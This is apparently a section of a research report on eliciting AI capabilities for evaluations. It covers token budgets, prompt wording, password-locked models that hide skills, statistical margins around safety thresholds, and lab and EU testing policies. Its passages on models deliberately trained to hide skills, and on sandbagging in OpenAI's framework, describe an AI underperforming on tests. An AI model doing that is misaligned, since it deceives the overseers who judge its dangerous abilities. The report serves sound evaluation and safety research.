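Testers can also let a model work for longer. The AI Security Institute study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Three were versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus and three were OpenAI models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

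Each model ran ten times on each task in the same scaffold. In five runs, the software reported whether each answer was correct, and in the other five it only confirmed that the answer was saved. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run, and on most benchmarks the run counted as a success if any answer was correct. When the record of a run passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced earlier parts with a summary. It ended a run early if the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row.

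The gains below are averages over all six models and both kinds of run:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
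| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench Hard (medicine) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The first two gains are measured from the top of the usual range, so a tester who normally stops at half a million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro could gain much more than 0.3 points by moving to 30 million. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points means each model solved about one and a half more on average. Results also varied between models, with a spread of about 10 or 11 points around the averages for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam.

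McFadyen and colleagues also used two sets of cybersecurity results that the Institute had collected earlier. The first covers ten models on 71 exercises in which the model must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. Each run could use up to 50 million tokens, and all ten models were still improving at that limit. The second covers five models on a simulated 32-step attack with a limit of 100 million tokens, at which three of the models were still improving.

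Longer runs raised scores partly because they allowed more answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting further answers raised the success rate 25.2 points above that of the first answer when the software flagged wrong answers, and 9.3 points when it did not. The larger gain requires a way to check answers, and even the smaller one includes correct answers that the model later abandoned. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

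They also split a fixed number of tokens among ten separate runs and scored them by pass@10. Compared with one long run, this raised the success rate from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50.1% to 78.4% on HealthBench. The gain was only 6.3 points on TerminalBench and 2.8 on each of the other two benchmarks. Short runs have too few tokens to make progress on tasks that require many steps in one environment.

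On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from splitting the budget across several runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Six models are too few to establish a trend, but the result is relevant to StoryCoder, whose advantage appeared only when a solver had several separate attempts. If newer models make better use of one long run, ten short attempts are a less natural way to use the budget.

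Longer runs are at least as useful for newer models as for older ones. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier, while the later ones generally kept improving as their budgets grew. Newer models also solved harder tasks, and did so more reliably on most benchmarks. Testing with a small fixed budget can therefore underestimate a new model by more than an old one.

### Careful prompting and stronger models

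A stronger model might need less help from its prompt's wording. Khan (2025) tested this in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems told as short everyday stories. One prompt contained only the problem, and another added an instruction to think step by step. In a third, which Khan calls Sculpting, the model was instructed to act as a "pure mathematical reasoning engine", use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, and avoid bringing in common sense from outside it.

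| Model | Problems | Problem only (%) | Step by step (%) | Sculpting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 86.0 | 91.0 | 93.0 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 88.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 94.0 | 96.4 | 94.0 |

Khan uses the term "Prompting Inversion" for the pattern in which strict rules help a middling model but hurt a stronger one. In one example, GPT-5 read "two times older" as three times the age when told to avoid common sense. With the simpler prompt, it read the phrase in its usual sense and got the problem right.

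The evidence for this claim is stronger for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o. GPT-5 failed 79 problems with the Sculpting prompt and 48 with the step-by-step prompt, a difference that is significant even if the two sets of failures don't overlap (p ≈ 0.008 in McNemar's test). On GPT-4o, Sculpting led by four problems out of 100, which isn't significant even if it gained four and lost none (p = 0.125). The grading software also looked first for the label "Final Answer", which only the Sculpting prompt required, so some of GPT-4o's gain could come from answers that were easier for the software to read.

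At least one of Khan's examples is also faulty. Khan lists the sequence 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 and says that each term equals its position plus the previous term. By that rule the second term should be 4. Khan accepts 18 as the next term and counts 17 as an error, although 17 continues the sequence as listed.

The best prompt added 9 points to GPT-4o's score and 2.4 to that of GPT-5, the stronger model. But GPT-5 failed only 6% of the problems without any advice, so it had little room to improve. Telling it to think step by step still reduced its failures by 39%.

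Evidence on how much wording matters for newer models is mixed. StoryCoder's gains were small on the newest models tested, which fits the idea that helpful wording matters less for such models. But Sayeedi and colleagues found wordings that sharply lowered average scores across a group that included models from 2026. The standard wording may be close to the best for a strong model, even if other wordings can still lower its score considerably.

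Mowshowitz, who writes regularly about new models, finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants. Mowshowitz considers it highly useful to people who know how to draw out its intelligence. This is one user's judgement, not a measurement, but it suggests that more capable models still need clear instructions.

### Testing elicitation on deliberately hidden skills

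None of these experiments shows the best score a model could reach. When a method raises a score from 40% to 60%, the model's best could be 60% or 90%. Researchers can get around this by deliberately hiding a skill in a model, so they know how much there is to recover.

For the programming experiments in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a DeepSeek model of 7 billion parameters. They trained it to write good programs when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate the poor programs of a much smaller model. Its score with the password shows what it can do. The researchers then tried to reach that score without the password.

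The experiments used four main kinds of task: programming, mathematics, explaining faults in code, and multiple-choice questions. On the three tasks with longer answers, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer carries so little information.

Examples from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, and programming examples helped with mathematics and vice versa. This often worked even when each area had its own password. Examples from an area outside the locked tasks were much less effective.

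When the example answers came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked model ended up better than Llama but often scored far below what it achieved with the password, however many examples it saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills after fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier Claude. They argue that such a test can underestimate the newer model's abilities.

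The researchers also tried to recover the skills without any good examples, using only a right-or-wrong mark for each answer. In one version, the model attempted 640 problems, they trained it on 64 of its best answers, and they repeated the cycle 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and in explaining faults, provided that the locked model's visible answers were already good enough. In mathematics, a model that imitated a very weak one rarely found a correct solution, so the training had little to reinforce.

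*The Elicitation Game* (2025) makes the hidden skills harder to recover. The researchers built ordinary password-locked models, as well as models made with a method based on circuit-breaking, which disrupts the internal activity that would produce a skilled answer. They then compared how well prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering (changing a model's internal activity while it runs) recovered the skills.

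On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the skill in both kinds of model, but steering did not. On programming, only fine-tuning recovered it in the circuit-broken models. The researchers found signs that combining methods works better than using one alone, and they recommend fine-tuning wherever testers have the access to do it.

### From locked models to ordinary ones

The failures in these experiments apply to ordinary models better than the successes do. If prompting cannot bring out a programming skill that researchers know a model has, then failing to find a better prompt is weak evidence that another model lacks the skill. But a method that recovers a password-locked skill may not recover one that is hidden for other reasons.

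Greenblatt and colleagues caution that a password lock follows a simple rule, while an ordinary model's failures can depend on the context in complicated ways. They also note that the locked models had just been trained in the hidden skill, which may have made it easier to recover. In a small experiment with artificial tasks, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked later.

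An ordinary model may also never produce a correct answer that training could reinforce. If the model is better at a task than any available person or model, nobody can supply examples of its best work. A password reveals only abilities that some prompt could bring out, so the experiments do not cover abilities that a model gains from new tools or extensive training.

A single example cannot teach a model to program, so if one example greatly improves its programs, the model must already have had most of the skill. With thousands of examples, testers can no longer tell whether they have revealed a skill or taught it. Prompts can raise the same problem. Greenblatt and colleagues note that a prompt containing a French–English dictionary may supply the skill it seems to reveal.

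This suggests a further test for the problems that a solver fails in their original wording but solves as stories. Unlike a password, a story may contain information about the problem. Researchers could fine-tune the solver on a few correct programs for some of these problems, using only the original wording. If it then solved many of the others without stories, it probably already had the ability but did not use it when given the original wording. If it did not, the result would be inconclusive, because fine-tuning can also fail to bring out a skill that a model has.

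### Gap sizes side by side

The gaps in this table come from different tasks, and their sizes do not rank the methods:

| Change | Model | Tasks | Before (%) | After (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's further training | GPT-4 | METR's agent tasks | 5 | 30 | 26 |
| METR's prompts, tools and added computation | GPT-4 | METR's agent tasks | 30 | 38 | 8, not significant |
| Best public scaffold instead of a simple one | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 33 | 62.2 | 29 |
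| Adapted setup instead of the standard one | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7 | 99.9 | 37 |
| Adapted setup instead of the standard one | GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 70.3 | 100 | 30 |
| About 80 times as many tokens | Average of six | Humanity's Last Exam | – | – | 12 |
| About twice as many tokens | Average of six | SWE-Bench Pro | – | – | 0.3 |
| Advice to think step by step | GPT-5 | GSM8K | 94.0 | 96.4 | 2.4 |
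| Stories added to the original, five attempts | Average of three | LiveCodeBench | 59.2 | 60.8 | 1.5 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are not directly comparable, although the gain from a better scaffold appears a hundred times as large as the gain from more computation. On SWE-bench Verified, the simple scaffold was limited to 2 million tokens, and the better one may have owed part of its lead to a higher limit. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gain from more computation was measured from 16 million tokens, after most of the benefit of a longer run had already appeared. To compare the two methods fairly, researchers would have to test both on the same tasks, with the same model and from the same starting point.

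## What a prompt-dependent score can establish

If better software can raise a model's score by 30 percentage points, the lower score did not measure the limit of the model's ability. It still showed that the model could solve some of the problems, but not that it was unable to solve the rest.

### Successes and failures

A success shows that the model can do the task under the conditions of the test, as long as the grader was right and the prompt contained no hint. The model may also have memorised a solution. In its guidelines for elicitation, METR tells testers to look for specific evidence of memorisation, such as long verbatim quotation of a known solution, and does not consider an unusually high score on one task sufficient.

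A failure shows only that the model did not produce a correct answer with this prompt and budget. Suppose a model fails a problem in all ten attempts at one prompt. If its true chance of success were 26% per attempt, it would still fail all ten times in about one case in twenty, so ten failures cannot rule out a chance that high. A hundred failures would lower that figure to about 3%, but only for that prompt, and the model might solve the problem nine times in ten with another wording.

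To claim that a model lacks an ability, testers therefore need to show that it fails under many different conditions. They also need evidence that their methods would have found the ability if it were there, which experiments with deliberately hidden skills can provide.

### Absent, partial and reliable abilities

Suppose a tester writes five faithful versions of each of 100 problems and gives the model one attempt at each version. The model solves 62% of the problems in the first style of wording, then 55%, 51%, 47% and 20% in the others. Each claim about the model's ability calls for a different figure:

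| Claim | Measure | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot solve such problems | Best result found | 62%, so the claim is false |
| The model solves some of them in ordinary use | Average over wordings | 47% |
| The model solves them however they are worded | Worst result found | 20%, so the claim is false |

The best result found is a lower bound on the model's ability, since an untried wording might do better. A good best result can show that the model has an ability, but a poor one can't prove that the model lacks it. Likewise, a poor worst result can show that the model is unreliable, but a good one doesn't prove that it is reliable, because nobody has tried every wording.

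The average depends on which wordings the tester includes and how much weight each gets. If 80% of real users wrote in the fifth style and the rest were spread evenly over the other four, the model would solve about 27% of their problems, not 47%.

### Who can use ten attempts

Pass@10 is useful only to someone who can tell which attempts worked. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each problem in one attempt, its pass@10 is 89%, but a programmer without tests still gets a correct program only 20% of the time.

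The same distinction matters for dangerous abilities. Someone trying to break into a computer can usually see whether an attack worked, so pass@10 is a reasonable measure of the risk if failed attempts have no consequences. If the first failure alerts the defenders, pass@1 is a better measure. Someone who asks for medical advice often cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, so pass@10 is badly misleading in that case.

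Reliability over several tasks has to be calculated separately, because a model that succeeds 95% of the time gets ten tasks in a row right only about 60% of the time.

### A score of 45% and a threshold of 50%

Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that can solve half of a set of 175 dangerous tasks. Its new model solves 79 of them, or 45%, so the safeguards seem unnecessary.

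Sampling error alone makes this doubtful. The standard error is 3.8 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 38% to 53%. Under an example protocol from METR (2024), if the interval includes the threshold, the company should either rerun all the tasks until the interval lies below the threshold or treat the model as above it. The calculation must correct for early stopping, because a company that stops at the first favourable result has had several chances to get one by luck.

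Running the same 175 tasks again reduces the uncertainty about how the model does on those tasks, but not about how it would do on others of the same kind. With one attempt per task, the company would need about 380 tasks to distinguish a score of 45% from one of 50%.

The prompt adds further doubt. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, cites Anthropic's finding that trivial formatting changes, such as replacing (A) with [A], can change accuracy on a multiple-choice test by about 5 points. A change of that size would bring the model to the threshold. Apollo also cites changes of up to 76 points in older open models, though that is an extreme case.

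To account for this, METR's protocol adjusts the measured score for the gains that further elicitation might bring, as a safety margin, before comparing it with the threshold. The table shows the example with four possible margins. In the last column, the upper end of the confidence interval plus the assumed gain has to stay below 50%.

| Assumed gain from further elicitation (points) | Adjusted score (%) | Highest measured score that avoids safeguards |
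|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 42.3% (74 tasks) |
| 3, as from a better wording | 48 | 39.4% (69 tasks) |
| 8, as from moderate work on prompts and tools | 53 | 34.9% (61 tasks) |
| 30, as from a much better setup | 75 | 14.3% (25 tasks) |

The model fails even with no assumed gain, because of sampling error. With a gain of 30 points it isn't close.

The company should base its margin on gaps measured with similar models and tasks. Adding a fixed number of points is crude, since a setup that adds 30 points to a score of 45% may add far fewer to a score of 14%. A margin that is too wide imposes safeguards on models that don't need them. METR suggests that when a model crosses a cautious threshold, the right response will often be to pause and develop better tests rather than adopt expensive protections immediately. But it warns that a company under pressure could design the new tests to give the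 result it wants.

OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in August 2026. Under its framework, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra, a then-unreleased model. It tightened its security controls and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet them.

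OpenAI acted without waiting for proof that the model had the ability, which is the right approach when an ability is dangerous. But the announcement contains no scores or margins, so outsiders cannot judge how close the model was to having it.

### Gains from luck

Trying many prompts can also make a score too high. Suppose a tester tries ten equally good prompts on 175 problems. On 115 of the problems, the model's result never changes, and on each of the other 60 it has an independent 50% chance of being right. With each prompt, the model solves an average of 30 of those 60, with a standard deviation of √(60 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 3.9 problems.

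The best of ten results from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which here is about 6 problems, or 3.4 percentage points. If a tester tries ten equally good prompts and reports only the best score, the model therefore appears to gain an average of 3.4 points. With a hundred prompts, the expected gain from luck is 5.6 points. By comparison, the three newest models in the StoryCoder experiment gained an average of 1.5 points from stories.

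The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of problems and report its score on another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls failing to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends three separate sets: two to five problems for free experimentation, 70–80% of the problems for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. Testers should not look at the last set until they have finished tuning.

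With 175 problems, this leaves 35 to 53 for the final score. At a score of 50%, the standard error would be 7 to 8 points, which is too imprecise for a decision about a nearby threshold. The Network presents its percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the number of problems in each set usually matters more. Testers with few problems can also divide them into five parts, choose a prompt using four, score it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used once for scoring. The result describes the procedure for choosing a prompt rather than any single prompt.

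Running the winning prompt again on the same problems would remove the advantage it got from chance variation in the model's answers, but not any advantage it got from advice that happens to suit those problems.

If high scores trigger safeguards, an inflated score errs on the side of caution, but it may lead a company choosing a programming assistant to pay for ability that the model does not have.

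### Comparisons between models

In the coin-flip example, if a developer tries ten prompts on its own model and one on an equally good rival model, its own model will lead by about 3.4 points. Any real improvement from better-suited prompts adds to that lead.

The Network separates the scoring of answers from the way models produce them. Scoring should be the same for every model, but prompts and settings can differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do. Even an identical prompt can be unfair if someone developed it on one of the models. To compare best performance, a tester should give each model the same number of trial prompts, the same computing budget and the same staff time. Also reporting each model's score with a common prompt would show how much the ranking depends on tailoring prompts and settings to each model.

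An open model's performance can also depend on which company runs it, because some providers reduce the precision of its calculations or limit how much text it can process at once. The Network therefore advises testers to record the provider.

Published safety tests are hard to compare for similar reasons. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) tabulated the methods eight companies reported. Anthropic reported results from five attempts on a virology test, OpenAI from twelve on hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind from ten to fifty on cybersecurity tests. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would have a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, 46% in twelve and 92% in fifty.

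### METR's guidelines

METR's guidelines set out a procedure for testing one model, with development tasks for tuning and separate test tasks for the score. The testers begin with basic elicitation, in which they fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best scaffold they have. If several versions of the model or scaffold exist, they use the one that performs best.

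They then run the development tasks and sort the failures into three types. Spurious failures, such as a bug cutting off the instructions or the model refusing for ethical reasons, have a simple fix that works on nearly every task. Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, have no obvious fix. Trade-offs have an easy fix that may cause other failures. For example, a model may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but less checking would lead to mistakes on other tasks.

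The testers fix every spurious failure and try to reduce the others. They can stop when they have dealt with all the major types of failure, or with the five most important causes if new ones keep appearing.

On the test tasks, the testers correct any remaining spurious failures, either by fixing the problem and running the task again or by counting the attempt as a success, but they don't correct real failures. They can decide beforehand whether to correct trade-offs on the test tasks too or fix them only on the development tasks.

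The testers then check for signs of trouble. A much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks suggests that they tuned too closely to the development tasks. Failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation. If removing or repeating runs significantly lowers the total score, METR treats this as evidence that someone is manipulating the result.

The testers should also apply the whole procedure to a well-known model, such as GPT-4, to see whether the score is reasonable. METR mentions a password-locked model as a further check but does not require one.

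Finally, the testers read every run that scored below the maximum, explain why the model failed, and write a report in which they declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically and that their safety margin is large enough. METR recommends checking these declarations later by having another team try to raise the score.

The weakest point is the sorting of failures. In the threshold example, the model solved 79 of 175 tasks. If the testers counted nine of the 96 failures as spurious, the score would rise to 50.3% and trigger the safeguards. METR acknowledges in its guide to these materials that sorting mistakes can lead to an overestimate. Outside reviewers can check the reasons only if the testers publish or share the records.

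Wording effects are also hard to classify in this scheme. If a general instruction to restate each problem as a story helped on nearly every problem, failures in the original wording would be spurious. If it helped on some problems and hurt on others, the failures would be trade-offs, which fits the existing evidence better. If a problem became solvable only because the story named the method, the original failure would be real.

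### The AI Security Institute's protocol

The AI Security Institute's protocol is a checklist for experiments on elicitation methods. At the design stage, which comes first, researchers choose a suitable baseline, decide what type of analysis to carry out, and run a small pilot study, which might reveal faults in the grading software. They also keep test material out of the development set and consider how the development and test sets differ.

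Researchers next improve the elicitation itself by finding and fixing severe failures, checking that the model is using its tools properly, and trying the prompting techniques that could help, including step-by-step reasoning. They then report the results in a common format, including the methods that did not work, so that colleagues do not repeat them.

The Institute also uses these experiments to estimate what different attackers could achieve. Attackers vary in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power, so some may be unable to use a method that needs many cooperating copies of a model. The Institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would have.

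METR gives more definite rules for handling failures and deciding when to stop. The Institute treats the more intuitive parts of the work as norms that will develop with experience. That is probably realistic, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether a particular team did enough.

### Legal and company requirements

The European Union's rules for advanced AI models include a voluntary code of practice with specific commitments on elicitation. Companies can show that they comply with the law by signing the code or in another way. The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not listed. Enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

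The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies only to the most advanced models. It requires signatories to use elicitation that is at least state of the art and that minimises the risk of underestimating a model. They must at least match what the relevant malicious users could do, and test the model with tools and software like those it will have in use. The code suggests that at least 20 working days is appropriate for most tests. It also requires enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that artificially lower the results.

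Signatories must add a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and the code lists under-elicitation among the uncertainties to take into account. They must explain the margin in a report to the EU's AI Office. The code doesn't set the size of the margin, the number of prompts or the computing budget, so how strict the requirement is depends largely on what the AI Office accepts as adequate.

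Before enforcement began, companies differed in how much they reported about elicitation. In the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 table, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported at least some of their elicitation methods, while Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud were marked "Not Mentioned". The first three also varied in how much detail they gave. OpenAI, for example, reported using special training, scaffolds and prompts where relevant, but did not specify which tests it used them for.

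OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) aims to measure the "full extent" of a model's abilities before release and during development. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the company as treating any one-time elicitation as a lower bound. If a model performs worse in tests than it would in real use (sandbagging), OpenAI plans to find a method that overcomes this or to use a conservative upper bound. Such an upper bound has to rest on an assumed gap between measured and actual ability, because the tests supply only a lower bound. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework remains the basis of its approach, alongside a new document on legal requirements.

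Anthropic has moved away from fixed tests. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to keep its existing protections if a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from its thresholds, without specifying a numerical safety margin. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the company cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. It relies instead on strong arguments for safety and on risk reports every three to six months. The reports must include the evidence on each model's abilities, and in some cases outside experts must review them.

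This flexibility makes sense when a test can become obsolete within months. It also makes the elicitation behind each argument matter more, because readers have no fixed procedure to check it against.

### How much elicitation is enough

One view is that testers should look for the best performance that any amount of effort could get from a model. The case for this is strongest when a company plans to publish the model's weights. Anyone could then fine-tune the model for years, including with methods that do not exist yet, and the company could not take it back. Theft of the weights would have a similar effect.

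The other view is that testers should measure what realistic users could get from a model. Testers who look for the maximum have no point at which to stop. Their results could also lead a company to restrict a useful model because of an ability that only a large, expert team could bring out. The Network notes that elicitation does not always aim at the upper limit, and a company needs results from typical use if it wants to know how well a model will answer its customers.

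The two standards are closer than they seem for a widely available model. If only one user in 10,000 could find a prompt that brings out a dangerous ability, a million users would include about a hundred who could, and one of them might publish the prompt. A realistic standard should therefore cover the best methods that are likely to spread, not just what an average user would try.

METR takes a middle position. It asks whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the result. Testers do not have to show that none of a hundred untried strategies would work. METR also suggests that the computation budget for each task be at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do it. For a task that takes a skilled person eight hours at 100 dollars an hour, the budget would be at least 1,600 dollars.

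This is a sensible default for a model that stays under its developer's control, because the developer can test again when methods improve. It is too weak for published weights, which need a larger margin because the developer can no longer act on the results of later tests.

### Reporting and preregistration

NIST, the US standards agency, still considers how scores depend on prompts an open research question. Until someone can predict the effect, readers need to know how testers obtained each score. The Network recommends keeping complete records of inputs and outputs, along with the model version, provider, prompts, settings and code. It also wants testers to record which settings they tried and rejected, and why. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether a score came from the only prompt tried or the best of a hundred.

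A usable report of a coding score could be short. It might state that a named version of a model solved 79 of 175 problems in their original wording, with one attempt each, at temperature 0.2 and without tools, and that the prompt was the best of ten when tested on 60 other problems. It should also give the default prompt's score and the confidence interval.

Preregistration means fixing a study's aims and methods before collecting the data. The Network considers it best practice for AI testing. In its version, the testers write, review and approve the planned experiments and a draft report before they start work with the model. This leaves them less room to choose the measure or comparison that gives the most convenient answer.

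Elicitation is harder to preregister than an ordinary experiment, because testers have to see how a model fails before they can design a better prompt. But they can still commit in advance to the number of prompts or hours of work, the rule for choosing among the prompts, the problems they will keep for the final score, and the main measure. For a safety test, they can also fix the threshold and the margin. A company that had committed to a margin of 8 points could not reduce it to zero after its model scored 40%.
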